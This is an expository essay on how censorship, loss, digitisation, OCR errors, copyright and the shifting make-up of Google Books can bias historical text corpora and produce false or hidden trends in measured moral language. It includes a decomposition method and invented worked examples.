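Cheap print included both religious tracts and bawdy songs, so its loss could bias a moral score in either direction. I know of no good estimate of the net effect, and one would be hard to make because the best evidence would be the lost texts themselves.

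Nineteenth-century collectors of medieval manuscripts also wanted to build national histories. Kestemont and colleagues point out that the collectors' interests both grew out of national identities and helped to create them. A collector looking for a nation's heroic origins would probably have valued tales of loyalty and courage more than other texts, but nobody has measured how much this affected what survived.

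### Censorship

Censorship is the clearest case in which moral and political views affected which books survived, because censors choose which books to suppress based on their content. In 1772 the Qianlong emperor of China ordered officials to collect books from across the empire for an imperial library, the *Siku Quanshu*, or Complete Library in Four Sections. Scribes copied about 3,500 works into it. Within two years, officials were also searching for books to destroy.

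The emperor's dynasty, the Qing, was Manchu and had conquered China in the seventeenth century. Officials mainly looked for writing that insulted the Manchus or mourned the preceding Ming dynasty. Historians usually put the number of banned titles at two to three thousand, many of which no longer exist. Editors also rewrote passages in the books they kept, for example replacing insulting words for northern peoples.

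Loyalty and authority are two of the five concerns in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, and this purge distorted the record of both. A corpus based on the *Siku Quanshu* would understate hostility to the dynasty. It could also hide some of the rise in defiance in the mid-seventeenth century, because so many of the banned books dated from the conquest. This affects current research because programmers trained SikuBERT, a language model for classical Chinese, on the collection.

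The purge left unusually good evidence of its own bias. Officials listed the books they banned, and some of those books survived in private houses or in Japan. Historians can therefore compare banned works with approved ones, which is rarely possible when books are lost in a fire.

Wartime losses depend less on a book's content, but they can still favour some authors. The Japanese invasions of Korea between 1592 and 1598 destroyed many older texts. The royal court had kept its official annals in four archives, and one set survived. A family with a single copy of a grandfather's letters had no such protection. A record with heavy random losses therefore tends to over-represent institutions that could keep duplicates.

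Commercial pressure could also act as censorship. Charles Mudie's lending library, the largest in Victorian Britain, bought so many copies of new novels that publishers catered to it, and Mudie refused books that he thought unfit for families. The novelist George Moore attacked him for this in 1885 after the library turned down his work. Moral content clearly mattered here, but it mainly affected what publishers printed and sold. Once a novel was in print, the deposit libraries were supposed to receive a copy even if Mudie had refused it.

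### Which Victorian novels have a digital copy?

For nineteenth-century printed books, scanning is often a bigger filter than physical loss. Measuring it requires a full list of what publishers issued. Such lists exist for British novels of the 1830s, and Riddell and Bassett (2020), in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, used them to check all the novels first published in 1838 and a random sample from 1836, 126 in total. They searched four large digital libraries and found a complete scan of the first edition for 106 of the novels, or 84%.

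| Author | One volume | Two or more volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 19 of 28 (68%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Men | 17 of 20 (85%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| Unknown | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

A novel in two or three volumes was expensive and prestigious, somewhat like a hardback today. Across all authors, 94% of multivolume novels have a scan, compared with 72% of single-volume novels. Women's novels were scanned less often than men's mainly when they appeared in one volume. Riddell and Bassett used a statistical model to account for the small numbers and estimated a 99% probability that multivolume novels by men have a higher scanning rate than single-volume novels by women.

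The overall effect is modest. About 79 of 200 novels chosen at random from the period would be by women, compared with about 74 of 200 chosen from the digital libraries. But the digital sample would contain about 17% too few single-volume novels by women and 13% too many multivolume novels by men.

The study doesn't show whether moral content made a difference, because Riddell and Bassett didn't compare novels by subject. They did include religious and didactic fiction, which some earlier bibliographies leave out. If those books tended to be short and cheap, the missing novels include some of the most openly moralising ones. That is a guess, but someone could test it with the same lists.

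The causes of the gender gap are also uncertain. Libraries may have preferred to collect prestigious books, or the kinds of novel that men tended to write. Riddell and Bassett found no sign that the British Library's scanning favoured either sex among single-volume novels, which suggests the gap came from what other libraries had bought.

The British Library had scanned none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836, but 20 of the 51 (39%) from 1838. If format had made no difference, the chance of finding no scans for 1836 would have been about 1 in 13,000, and the researchers have no explanation for it. Anyone who relied on these scans alone would think that multivolume novels first appeared between 1836 and 1838.

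Moral judgements may have affected scanning in another way. Riddell and Bassett note that mass scanning projects worked through whole shelves and tended to skip special collections. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the British Museum's library kept books it considered obscene in a locked "Private Case" and left them out of the general catalogue. The library preserved these books, but in the kind of collection that scanning projects tended to skip.

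Novels are also unusually well covered. Riddell and Bassett cite an earlier check of 1,540 mid-twentieth-century American government documents, of which 53% were in Google Books and 28% in HathiTrust.

### Newspapers and state records

Newspapers came out more often than books and reached more people, but far fewer of their pages have been scanned. Kaspar Beelen and colleagues, in *Bias and Representativeness in Digitized Newspaper Collections* (2022), compared digitised British papers with Victorian press directories. These annual guides helped advertisers decide where to buy space, so they listed each paper's price and declared politics. Beelen and colleagues found that the digitised papers differ from the press as a whole in both price and politics.

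A penny paper and a sixpenny one had different readers, and a Liberal and a Conservative paper would have covered the same strike in different moral terms. If the mix of scanned papers changes from decade to decade, the resulting composition effect can look like moral change.

Practical choices can skew a scanned collection without any political intention. A long, complete run is more useful to a scanning project than a radical weekly that folded after six issues, and short-lived papers often argued for unpopular causes.

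The same problem is easier to see in a corpus that covers many centuries. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 17.7 million documents from the seventh century to 2025. Before the late nineteenth century, most of the text comes from royal and government records, and the main alternative is a large collection of scholars' writings. In the twentieth century, newspapers become the main source, and a single newspaper archive supplies 76% of all the documents in the corpus.

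Writers mostly used Classical Chinese until about 1890, then began shifting rapidly to the Korean alphabet. A graph of moral vocabulary across that date would compare officials writing in one language with journalists writing in another. Song and colleagues also warn that the corpus heavily over-represents modern texts.

### The copyright cutoff

In the United States in 2026, anyone may freely copy and reuse works published before 1931. The cutoff moves forward a year each January because copyright in older published works lasts 95 years. Libraries can scan later books, but they generally can't give away the full text. Collections of free books therefore contain far fewer titles from the years after 1930, although publishers were issuing more than ever.

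This cutoff is inconvenient for studying moral change. A free corpus can cover the campaign for women's votes, but it has little from the civil rights movement. The supply of free text also drops off shortly before George Gallup began modern opinion polling in 1935, so researchers can't easily use polls to test what the text suggests about public opinion.

American books from 1931 to 1963 are out of copyright if their owners failed to renew it, though someone has to check each title. Owners had more reason to renew books that still sold, so commercial failures are probably overrepresented among the books that are out of copyright. For books still in copyright, HathiTrust lets researchers compute word counts and other statistics without giving them the text. This is enough for many studies of vocabulary but doesn't provide a training set that anyone can download.

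In most of Europe, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A 1925 novel by someone who died in 1930 entered the public domain in 2001, while one by someone who died in 1980 will stay protected until 2051. Public-domain European texts from the early twentieth century therefore over-represent authors who were old at the time or died young. In Korea, Song and colleagues could release in full only the texts from before 1963, which made up 42% of their documents.

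### Where OCR goes wrong

OCR software has to find the blocks of text on a page, put the lines in order and identify each letter. Old documents cause errors at every stage. Ink fades or shows through from the other side of the paper. Newspaper columns sit so close together that the software may read straight across them. Many older scans come from microfilm, which has already lost some detail. Unusual spellings add to the errors, because software often uses a list of known words to settle doubtful letters.

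Scanning errors are unevenly distributed, and some change moral words. Until about 1800, English printers used a "long s" (ſ) that looks almost exactly like an f. Software that misreads it turns "sin" into "fin", which removes a moral word from the count, and "soul" into "foul", which adds a word of disgust that the author never used.

Scanning errors can create a false trend. Suppose writers used "sin" 100 times per million words both before and after 1800. If the software misreads 40% of the earlier uses and 2% of the later ones, the count rises from 60 to 98. A graph would show a 63% increase in the use of "sin" when only the printed form of the letter "s" had changed.

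OCR accuracy also varies by language, because developers have had more reason to perfect it for modern English print than for German blackletter type or Korean mixed script. People who build training sets often discard pages that look garbled, so errors can also affect which texts are chosen. Old pages, cheaply printed pages and pages in less common scripts are the most likely to be discarded.

### A library turned into training data

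These filters combine in Harvard Library's collection. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe 1,075,899 volumes from the library's scanning partnership with Google, which began in 2006, in *Institutional Books 1.0*. They released the text of the 983,004 volumes that they believe are out of copyright, a total of 242 billion tokens. This dataset supplied nearly all the training text for Luo and colleagues' 1913 model.

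Copyright had shaped the collection long before the release. Only 1.6% of the volumes had a known copyright, which suggests that Harvard and Google mostly scanned older books. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% date from 1820 to 1920, and more than half from 1880 to 1910. A model trained on the whole collection without regard to date would mostly learn how people wrote around the end of the nineteenth century.

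Nearly a third of the volumes have no usable date. Cargnelutti and colleagues set aside the dates of periodicals because the library catalogue often gives the years of a magazine's full run instead of the year of each volume. Magazines are therefore among the first texts excluded from any graph over time, although they often followed public arguments more closely than books did.

The collection includes more than 250 languages, but most of them have very little text:

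| Language | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| English | 43.8% |
| German | 17.3% |
| French | 14.0% |
| Italian | 4.0% |
| Latin | 3.2% |
| Spanish | 2.2% |
| Russian | 2.1% |
| All others | 13.4% |

Latin outranks Spanish, although hardly anyone spoke Latin at home in the nineteenth century. One would expect this from a university library, which bought what its scholars needed.

A classifier that Cargnelutti and colleagues trained on catalogue records put 24% of the volumes under language and literature, 13% under law, and 12% under philosophy, psychology and religion. It put more volumes under law than under social science, political science and education combined. Much of the moral language in this collection therefore probably comes from lawyers, clergymen and philosophers, who wrote about right and wrong as part of their work.

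The scans are fairly good on average. Google's quality score for the OCR averages 88 out of 100, and a separate tool gives almost the same average. But the two scores differ by about ten points for the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and Cargnelutti and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. A researcher who kept only high-scoring volumes could end up with a different mix of periods depending on which score they used. The separate tool recognises only 80 languages, so its scores are less reliable for many smaller languages.

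Cargnelutti and colleagues also cleaned up the text, but only for English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. One aim was to remove running heads, the titles printed at the top of each page. If a 300-page book of sermons has "The Wages of Sin" at the top of every page, the raw text contains 300 extra uses of "sin". Their program identified only about 4.6 million running heads in 335 million pages, and the researchers acknowledge that it missed a great many. They published the original text alongside the cleaned version, so others can try to improve on it.

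## What is wrong with Google Books as a record of culture?

The Google Books Ngram data are a free set of yearly word counts from millions of scanned books. An n-gram is a run of n words, so "slavery" is a 1-gram and "the slave trade" is a 3-gram. The files list how many times each n-gram appears in each year's books. The Ngram Viewer, Google's public website for the data, divides that number by the year's total and plots the result over time. Xie and colleagues' graph of "slavery" shifting into vice also relied on Google's scans.

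Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues introduced the Google Books data in the journal *Science* in 2011 and called their approach "culturomics". They estimated that publishers had issued about 129 million editions since the invention of the printing press. Google had scanned over 15 million, mostly from university libraries, and the team kept the 5 million with the best scans and catalogue records, about 4% of all editions. *How Google Books misrepresents socio-cultural-linguistic evolution* (Dodds, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces several pages of their paper next to later criticism.

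Michel and colleagues drew a bold conclusion from the counts: "We are forgetting our past faster with each passing year". Mentions of the year "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only ten. The researchers also used the counts to look for censorship, for example by comparing how often the Jewish painter Marc Chagall was named in German and English books during Nazi rule.

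Google's *Release Notes* (2024) lists four versions of the data. The second had grown to 8 million books. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (Younes and Reips, 2019) puts that at 6% of all books ever published.

| Version | Books | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5 million | First version, in seven languages |
| 2012 | 8 million | Better OCR and catalogue records, Italian added, a much smaller fiction set |
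| 2019 (generated February 2020) | Over 14 million in American English, Spanish and German alone | Coverage up to 2019 |
| Current (since July 2024) | No published total | Updates every quarter, searches of up to seven words |

The current version has no permanent identifier, so two people who draw the same chart six months apart can get different lines. Researchers who need a fixed file can use the 2019 version. *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs*, published in April 2026, describes the 2019 version as the newest available for download.

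Google leaves out magazines and other serials, books with poor scans, and any n-gram that occurs in fewer than 40 books. If a small dissenting movement's slogan appeared in 39 books, it would show up as a flat line at zero.

### One copy of each book

*Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold hundreds of thousands of copies, but each edition enters the data as one book, as does a volume of sermons that sold fifty. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, compare the data to a library with one copy of every book. In Slate's *Is Google Books Leading Researchers Astray?* (2015), Dodds says that *A Tale of Two Cities* barely affects the data even in periods when it was widely read.

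Prolific authors gain the most influence over word frequencies. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the 2012 fiction data, "Lanny" is more common than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. By contrast, "Frodo" appears in the mid-1950s and then mostly declines, although *The Lord of the Rings* went on to find millions more readers.

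How much this matters depends on the word. Eleven novels can dominate the count for an unusual name, but they would barely change the counts for "duty" or "sin", which appear in huge numbers of books by different people. For moral vocabulary, the bigger problem is that the counts don't show which books people read.

Daniel Shore, a literary scholar, doubts that Google was thorough enough to avoid duplicates. If he is right, some books are counted more than once, but nobody outside Google can tell which ones.

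### Scientific writing and the two fiction sets

Pechenick and colleagues' more damaging finding is about the kinds of book in the data. To find out which words account for the difference between two decades, they used a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let p be a word's share of all words in the earlier decade, q its share in the later one, and m the average of the two. The word then contributes

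−m log₂ m + ½ (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

bits to the total. If both decades use every word equally often, the total is 0. If they have no words in common, it is 1.

Common words count for a lot in this measure. Suppose "slavery" rose from 10 to 30 uses per million words while "the" fell from 60,000 to 56,000, a drop of only 7%. "The" would still contribute about 13 times as much as "slavery". The measure is therefore better at detecting changes in the kind of writing than changes in ideas.

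The researchers compared every pair of decades from the 1800s to the 1990s in the 2009 and 2012 versions of two data sets, all English books and English Fiction. Between the 1930s and the 1940s, "war", "Hitler" and "Nazi" all became more common, as the history would suggest. But in the 2012 version of all English books, the ten biggest contributions to the difference between those two decades came from the years 1938 to 1947, written as numbers.

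The comparison of the 1950s with the 1980s is the most revealing:

| Data set | Became more common | Became less common |
|---|---|---|
| All English, 2012 | Parentheses, years, "computer", "data", "percent", "women" | "the", "of", "which", "he", "his" |
| English Fiction, 2009 | Parentheses, years, "patients", "therapy", "et", "al" | "he", "his", "which", "said" |
| English Fiction, 2012 | Full stops, "her", "she", "okay", swear words | Semicolons, "which", "Mr.", "shall", "must" |

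Google's 2009 fiction set contains terms that are rare in novels, such as "et al." and phrases about patients' response to therapy. Pechenick and colleagues conclude that it included large numbers of medical journals. Google says it excludes serials, so some of this text may have come from conference proceedings, or from journals that a library had catalogued as books. A researcher who checked a result against the fiction set in 2010 was therefore partly checking it against medical writing. Google's 2012 fiction set is much smaller and largely free of this problem, although many of its fast-rising words from the 1940s are characters' names.

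Technical writing grows throughout the twentieth century in the general English data. "Figure" with a capital F, as in "Figure 3", overtakes "figure" in the 1960s. This undermines the claim about forgetting the past, because scientific papers cite recent work by year, so more science means more mentions of recent dates. Mentions of each successive year reach a higher peak in the general data, but not in the 2012 fiction set. Pechenick and colleagues think the change reflects how scientists cite each other's work, and I find that more convincing than a general loss of memory.

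The same effect can look like a moral trend. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, "church", "God" and "religion" became less common in the general English data, while "State", "General", "Union" and "Constitution" became more common. This could reflect secularisation or the extra military and political writing around the American Civil War, and the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Word shares have to add up to 100%, so the extra writing would lower the share of religious words even if religious authors wrote exactly as before.

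The long s also distorts these comparisons. The word "fame" contributed most to the difference between the 1800s and the 1810s, and its frequency fell because the software misread "same" as "fame" less often.

Scientific publishing expanded enormously, so even a perfect sample of everything in print would contain more and more of it. The growing share of scientific texts in Google Books therefore does not prove that Google sampled badly. The mistake is to treat the collection as a measure of how ordinary people spoke or thought. Pechenick and colleagues advise researchers working in English to use only the 2012 fiction set or to correct for the scientific texts. In a companion paper on that fiction set, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) still call the data worth studying, provided that users understand the caveats.

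### Reprints, wrong dates and missing records

Google dates each book by its year of publication, which may be long after it was written. Publishers reprint many out-of-copyright books, so an 1850 sermon reissued in 2016 can count as language from 2016. The historian Benjamin Schmidt noticed that "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016, according to *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet. Reprints are a much more likely cause than people starting to use these pronouns again.

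Some books in Google Books are misdated. Language Log's *A new chapter for Google Ngrams* (2012) calls faulty dating a "long-standing concern", but welcomes the improved records in that year's version. Wrong dates do the most harm in early decades, which contain so few books that a handful of misdated ones can create a spike.

Users could correct many of these problems if they knew which books were in the data, but Google doesn't tell them. For copyright reasons, the public files leave out authors, titles and subjects, as well as rare phrases that might identify an author. A user can see that "patients" became more common in the 2009 fiction set, but can't look up which books account for the increase.

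The linguist Alexander Koplenig centred a critique on this problem. Younes and Reips report that he showed that without proper metadata (information about each book, such as its author and subject), researchers cannot rule out that a trend comes from a change in the mix of books. Chagall's name would become rarer in German if the Nazis suppressed it, but also if the sample contained fewer art books from those years. Historians have plenty of other evidence that Chagall's name was suppressed, but the data are far less useful for discovering censorship that isn't already known.

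Younes and Reips find that the use of religious words in Russian books fell around the 1920s, stayed low and rose again in the 1990s, which fits the Soviet campaign against religion. But they acknowledge Koplenig's point that a change in the sample could have produced part of the pattern. Even if censorship explains all of it, the graph is a poor measure of belief, because many Russians kept practising their religion in secret.

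### The dispute over depressive language

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) asked whether whole societies can become more depressed. People with depression are prone to cognitive distortions, overly negative and inaccurate ways of thinking, such as expecting a meeting to be "a complete disaster". The team listed 241 short English phrases meant to capture such thinking, including "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a", and made similar lists for Spanish and German. An earlier study had found that people with depression used the English phrases more often than a random sample of people did. A phrase counts whatever comes after it, so "I am a loser" and "I am a lady" both count.

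The researchers searched about 9.0 million American books, 3.8 million German ones and 1.7 million Spanish ones in the 2019 version of the data. They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of full stops, exclamation marks and question marks to get its frequency per sentence. They expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that phrase's average for 1895 to 2019.

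In American books, the phrases became rarer for most of the twentieth century and reached a low in 1978. Then they surged to almost two standard deviations above their typical level since 1900, higher than during the Great Depression or either world war. The Spanish phrases began to climb in 1984, and the German ones jumped in 2007. The German phrases had also peaked around both world wars, which the team took as a sign that the method detected real distress.

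Bollen and colleagues argued that the growth of scientific writing worked against their finding, because more technical books should make phrases like "I am a" rarer. This is reasonable for most of the twentieth century, but the mix later shifted toward fiction. *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, which Bollen co-wrote, estimates that fiction made up about 5% of the English data until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Broadstreet explains that Google's older books came from library shelves, while many newer ones came through agreements with publishers, with a dramatic change around 2000.

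The long decline in depressive phrases therefore coincides with the growth of scientific writing, and their rise begins soon after fiction starts to grow.

Schmidt attacked *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* on Twitter within days, arguing that Google had simply taken in different books. Benzon (2021) had shared the study's findings in a blog post with the same title, then added a correction calling the study "deeply flawed". Benzon also quotes Schmidt's complaint that the 2009 and 2012 versions of the Google Books data came with academic papers, while the version generated in 2020 seemed to be "basically undocumented".

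Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) then made the case in a letter to the journal, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. They first found that words more typical of fiction tended to have risen more in frequency. They also found that the depressive phrases rose and fell with the individual words in them. This is what one would expect if the data simply contained more personal, conversational prose.

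In *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) replied to both points. On the first, they agreed that their phrases were about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they observed. They also subtracted the fiction set from the English data and got almost the same curve. They said the second result was inevitable, since any text that contains "completely bad" also contains "completely" and "bad".

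The 16% is plausible. If the phrases were 43% more common in fiction than in everything else, a rise in fiction's share from 5% to 35% would increase their overall frequency by about 13%:

(0.65 + 0.35 × 1.43) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 1.43) ≈ 1.13.

The comparison with the observed rise is harder to assess, because the published curves are in standard deviations and the reply doesn't convert them into percentages. If a phrase's standard deviation were 8% of its average frequency, a 16% rise would be two standard deviations, about the size of the American surge.

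The reply also relies on a comparison with 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases, which showed no similar surge. This controls for a general tilt towards recent language, but not for the growing share of fiction, because random phrases aren't especially typical of fiction. A fairer comparison would use random phrases that are also 43% more common in fiction.

The best evidence in the reply comes from subtracting the fiction set, which makes it unlikely that books labelled as fiction produced the surge on their own. But the label covers only books that a library or publisher identified as fiction, and the switch to publishers could have changed the non-fiction too. If memoirs and self-help books replaced academic monographs, "I am a" would become more common without anyone's thinking becoming more distorted.

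*The rise and fall of rationality in language* gives Bollen and colleagues some support. It tracks words related to intuition and rationality, and finds that their use changed in much the same way in fiction and non-fiction. The surge in intuitive language was larger in the full data than in non-fiction alone, so the growth of fiction seems to explain only part of it. Something similar could be true of the depressive phrases. The change in Google's suppliers also can't explain the wartime peaks in German, because it came decades later.

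Still, I don't think the study shows that societies became more depressed. The study acknowledges that the phrases may not reflect society's wellbeing, and the researchers' reply doesn't address changes in non-fiction. A list of the books would help a lot to settle the matter.

### Making better use of the data

Younes and Reips believe that careful methods can rescue many Google Books studies. They recommend five checks:

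1. Compare several languages.
2. Repeat English analyses in the fiction set.
3. Check other forms of each word, such as "saints" as well as "saint".
4. Add synonyms, so that one word's change of meaning can't decide the result.
5. Give each word equal weight, and subtract the trend in very common words such as "the".

The last check is necessary because even neutral words drift. "The" lost about a fifth of its frequency over the twentieth century.

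They tried out the checks on 20 religious words from 1900 to 2000. In American and British books, the words declined under every method. In Italian, the answer depended on the method. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly steady fall, and +1 a perfectly steady rise:

| Method used for Italian | Correlation with year |
|---|---|
| Add up the raw frequencies | −0.64 |
| Give each word equal weight | +0.24 |
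| Equal weight, minus the trend in common words | +0.51 |
| The same, with synonyms only | −0.36 |
| The same, with original words, synonyms and their commonest forms | −0.14 (not significant) |

The first four results are all statistically significant, so a researcher could have used this data to publish evidence of either a religious decline or a religious revival in Italy. Only about 3% of the earlier psychological studies that Younes and Reips reviewed used both synonyms and some form of standardisation.

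These checks protect well against an unlucky choice of words but much less well against a change in the mix of books, because all of them use Google's own data. Bollen and colleagues found their surge in three languages, which is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a change in how Google acquired its books could have affected all three. Younes and Reips avoid the worst of this problem by stopping at 2000. The fiction check exists only for English.

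Recent studies still have these problems. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books*, published in November 2024, looks for changes in authoritarian and moral language after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It acknowledges that the mix of books shifts over time and repeats its tests on the fiction set. But the attacks nearly coincided with the change in Google's sources, so a before-and-after comparison is especially risky. The 2026 wildfire study calls the data a relatively reliable guide to the general popularity of terms if researchers follow best practices. But Google Books is like a library with one copy of each book, so it is least suited to measuring popularity.

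Ted Underwood, who led the research on women's share of fiction, takes a more moderate view than the Vermont team. He told Slate that Google Books isn't a bad corpus for studying cultural change, but that "you'd need more than one corpus for that". He cited a study that used the data to make broad claims about changing ideas of childhood in the mid-twentieth century but overlooked that parenting manuals emerged as a genre in that period.

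In an early blog post, Underwood also defended the data as a way of finding questions. The graphs had led him to notice that "diction" and "excite" were fashionable words in the late eighteenth century, which he wouldn't have guessed. He didn't claim the graphs proved anything. Finding questions seems the right use for them, since a false lead does little harm if someone then reads the books.

Other collections tell researchers more about the books they are counting. Schmidt and two colleagues built HathiTrust+Bookworm, which plots how often words appear in HathiTrust's scans and lets users separate the results by subject and place of publication. A researcher could use it to check whether "sin" became rarer within books on religion or declined overall only because those books became a smaller share of the total.

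The Corpus of Historical American English deliberately includes fiction, magazines, newspapers and non-fiction, but it is only about a thousandth of the size of Google's 2012 English data. *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English* describes over 475 million words and offers a list of all 107,000 texts. The corpus is large enough to follow a common word such as "duty", but rare phrases may turn up only a few times in a decade.

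## When does a biased corpus produce a false moral trend?

The average attitude in a corpus can shift because authors changed their views, or because the corpus gained more authors who already held the new view. Pechenick and colleagues found that scientific writing made up a growing share of Google Books, and the share of fiction written by women fell between 1850 and 1950. Both are changes in the mix of texts. A formula from demography can separate a change of views from a change in the mix.

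### Splitting a trend in two

Start by sorting the texts into groups, such as men and women, or novels and sermons. Let s be a group's share of the corpus, and let a be its attitude, for example the percentage of its texts that support a reform. The corpus average, m, is each group's share times its attitude, added up over all the groups:

m = Σ s × a.

Between year 1 and year 2, the average changes by

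m₂ − m₁ = Σ ½(s₁ + s₂)(a₂ − a₁) + Σ ½(a₁ + a₂)(s₂ − s₁).

The first sum, the within-group change, multiplies each group's change in attitude by the group's average share. The second sum, the composition effect, multiplies each group's change in share by its average attitude. The dispute between Schmidt and colleagues and Bollen and colleagues over depressive phrases in Google Books was about the size of the composition effect.

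The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from one having older residents. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that the method needs only each group's share and rate, not individual records. That suits historical texts, because a library can often publish totals for books it can't legally distribute. The method helps less with the public Google Books files, which include a separate fiction set but don't identify authors or subjects.

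The split depends partly on the choice of weights. Suppose group B's support for a reform rises from 60% to 80% while its share of the texts rises from 10% to 50%, and group A's support stays at 20%. The corpus average rises from 24% to 50%. B's change of mind accounts for 2 of those 26 points if weighted by the first year's shares, 10 if weighted by the second year's, and 6 if weighted by the average of the two, as in Kitagawa's method. She also developed a three-part version that reports the overlap between the change in support and the change in shares separately, which here would be 8 points.

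The formula also doesn't identify causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives it from the ordinary rule for the change in a product and calls the result "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning". A large composition effect means the mix of texts changed, but the cause could be a school law, a publisher's new list or a scanning contract.

### A false trend and a hidden trend

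In the first two of three invented examples, groups A and B each make up half of the population.

In Example 1, 20% of group A and 60% of group B support a reform, and neither rate changes. Group B's share of the texts grows from 10% to 50%. Measured support therefore rises from 24% (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) to 40% (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60), a false trend of 16 percentage points.

With two groups, the composition effect is the gap between their attitudes times the change in one group's share, here 40 points × 0.4 = 16 points. A change in the mix therefore matters only to the extent that the groups disagree. Replacing half the male novelists with women would not change a moral score if the men and women wrote about the topic in the same way.

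True support in this example was 40% all along, but anyone who extended the trend for another period of the same length would predict 56%. The trend is false because the later texts represent the population perfectly and the earlier ones don't. A digitisation project that finds neglected authors only for its later decades could therefore create a false trend while making its corpus more representative.

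**Example 2: a hidden trend.** Support rises by 20 points in both groups, from 20% to 40% in A and from 60% to 80% in B, so true support rises from 40% to 60%. But B's share of the texts falls from 50% to 10%, so the corpus average rises only from 40% to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44%. The composition effect offsets 16 points of the gain, and a researcher who saw only the average would report that opinion had barely moved.

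A bigger shift in the mix can reverse the trend. If B's share fell from 90% to 10%, the corpus average would drop from 56% to 44% even though every group became more favourable. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Disease statistics provide a real example of the same problem. According to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, yearly dengue cases rose from about 96 to 120 per 100,000 people between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. The rate rose in every age group, which alone would have added about 44 cases per 100,000. But the population was ageing, and older Thais catch dengue less often, which offset about 19 of those cases. The overall rate therefore understated the increase in risk by more than 40%. Health officials could discover this because they knew the patients' ages, but a historian with unsigned pamphlets doesn't have the equivalent information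 about who wrote them.

### Selection by later approval

**Example 3: survival by later approval.** Of every 100 texts written in some year, 20 oppose slavery. Later generations agree with those 20, so they keep 60% of them but only 20% of the other 80. That leaves 12 antislavery texts and 16 others, so 43% of the surviving texts oppose slavery.

The past now looks better than it was, and later change looks smaller. If opposition eventually reaches 60% and nearly everything from this later period survives, the corpus shows a rise of 17 points, from 43% to 60%, when the real rise was 40 points.

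The factor of three is invented, and the real one could be much smaller. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because selection depends on what the people who control the texts approve of. For example, Mississippi officials kept blunt interviews with formerly enslaved people from reaching Washington, selecting against testimony that later readers came to value.

A constant rule for keeping texts doesn't produce a constant error. If antislavery texts are always three times as likely to survive, the results are:

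| Texts written that oppose slavery | Surviving texts that oppose slavery | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | +9 points |
| 20% | 43% | +23 points |
| 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 80% | 92% | +12 points |

A real rise from 5% to 20% would look about twice as large as it was, while a rise from 50% to 80% would look little more than half as large. The same archive could therefore overstate the early part of a moral change and understate the later part.

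Comparing odds avoids this problem. The odds are the number of opposing texts divided by the number of all other texts, and the filter triples them at any level of opposition. If opposition rises from 5% to 20% of the texts people wrote, its odds grow 4.75 times, both among all those texts and among the survivors. This works only if the factor stays at three, and someone who sees only the survivors can't check that.

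Kitagawa's formula offers little protection against this kind of selection. Suppose a researcher splits the corpus by the author's sex, and libraries have favoured antislavery texts by men and women alike. The estimated attitudes of both groups will then be wrong, and the formula will count the distortion as within-group change.

### When does bias cancel out?

A constant error in the average cancels out of a trend, as explained earlier, so what matters is whether the error stays constant. With two groups, it comes from a simple product:

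error = (B's share of the corpus − B's share of the population) × (B's attitude − A's attitude).

The first factor is how over-represented B is, and the second is the gap in attitudes. If both stay the same, the trend is right. It is also right if either factor is zero throughout, because then the corpus average is correct in every year. The trend would also be right if changes in the two factors happened to offset each other.

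Researchers often try to keep the mix of texts constant. This deals with the first factor, provided that the groups' shares of the population haven't changed either, but it does nothing about the second. In another invented case, educated people are 20% of the population and write every text in the corpus:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated people | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
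| Everyone else | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Whole population | 24% | 38% | +14 points |
| Corpus | 40% | 70% | +30 points |

The make-up of the corpus never changes, but the corpus makes the reform look more than twice as fast as it was because the people missing from it changed their minds more slowly. If they had changed faster, the corpus would have understated the trend. Reweighting can't fix this, because the missing group has no texts to give more weight to.

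Different groups' attitudes sometimes change in parallel. *Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders* reports on yearly surveys from 2014 to 2024. Younger women were less prejudiced than older women, but prejudice fell at a similar rate among women of every age. A corpus written only by the older women would have overstated the level of prejudice but shown roughly the right trend. Men born from 1991 to 1995, however, showed no significant change, so a corpus written only by them would have missed the decline. Researchers can't check which groups changed together in 1814 because there are no comparable polls from that time.

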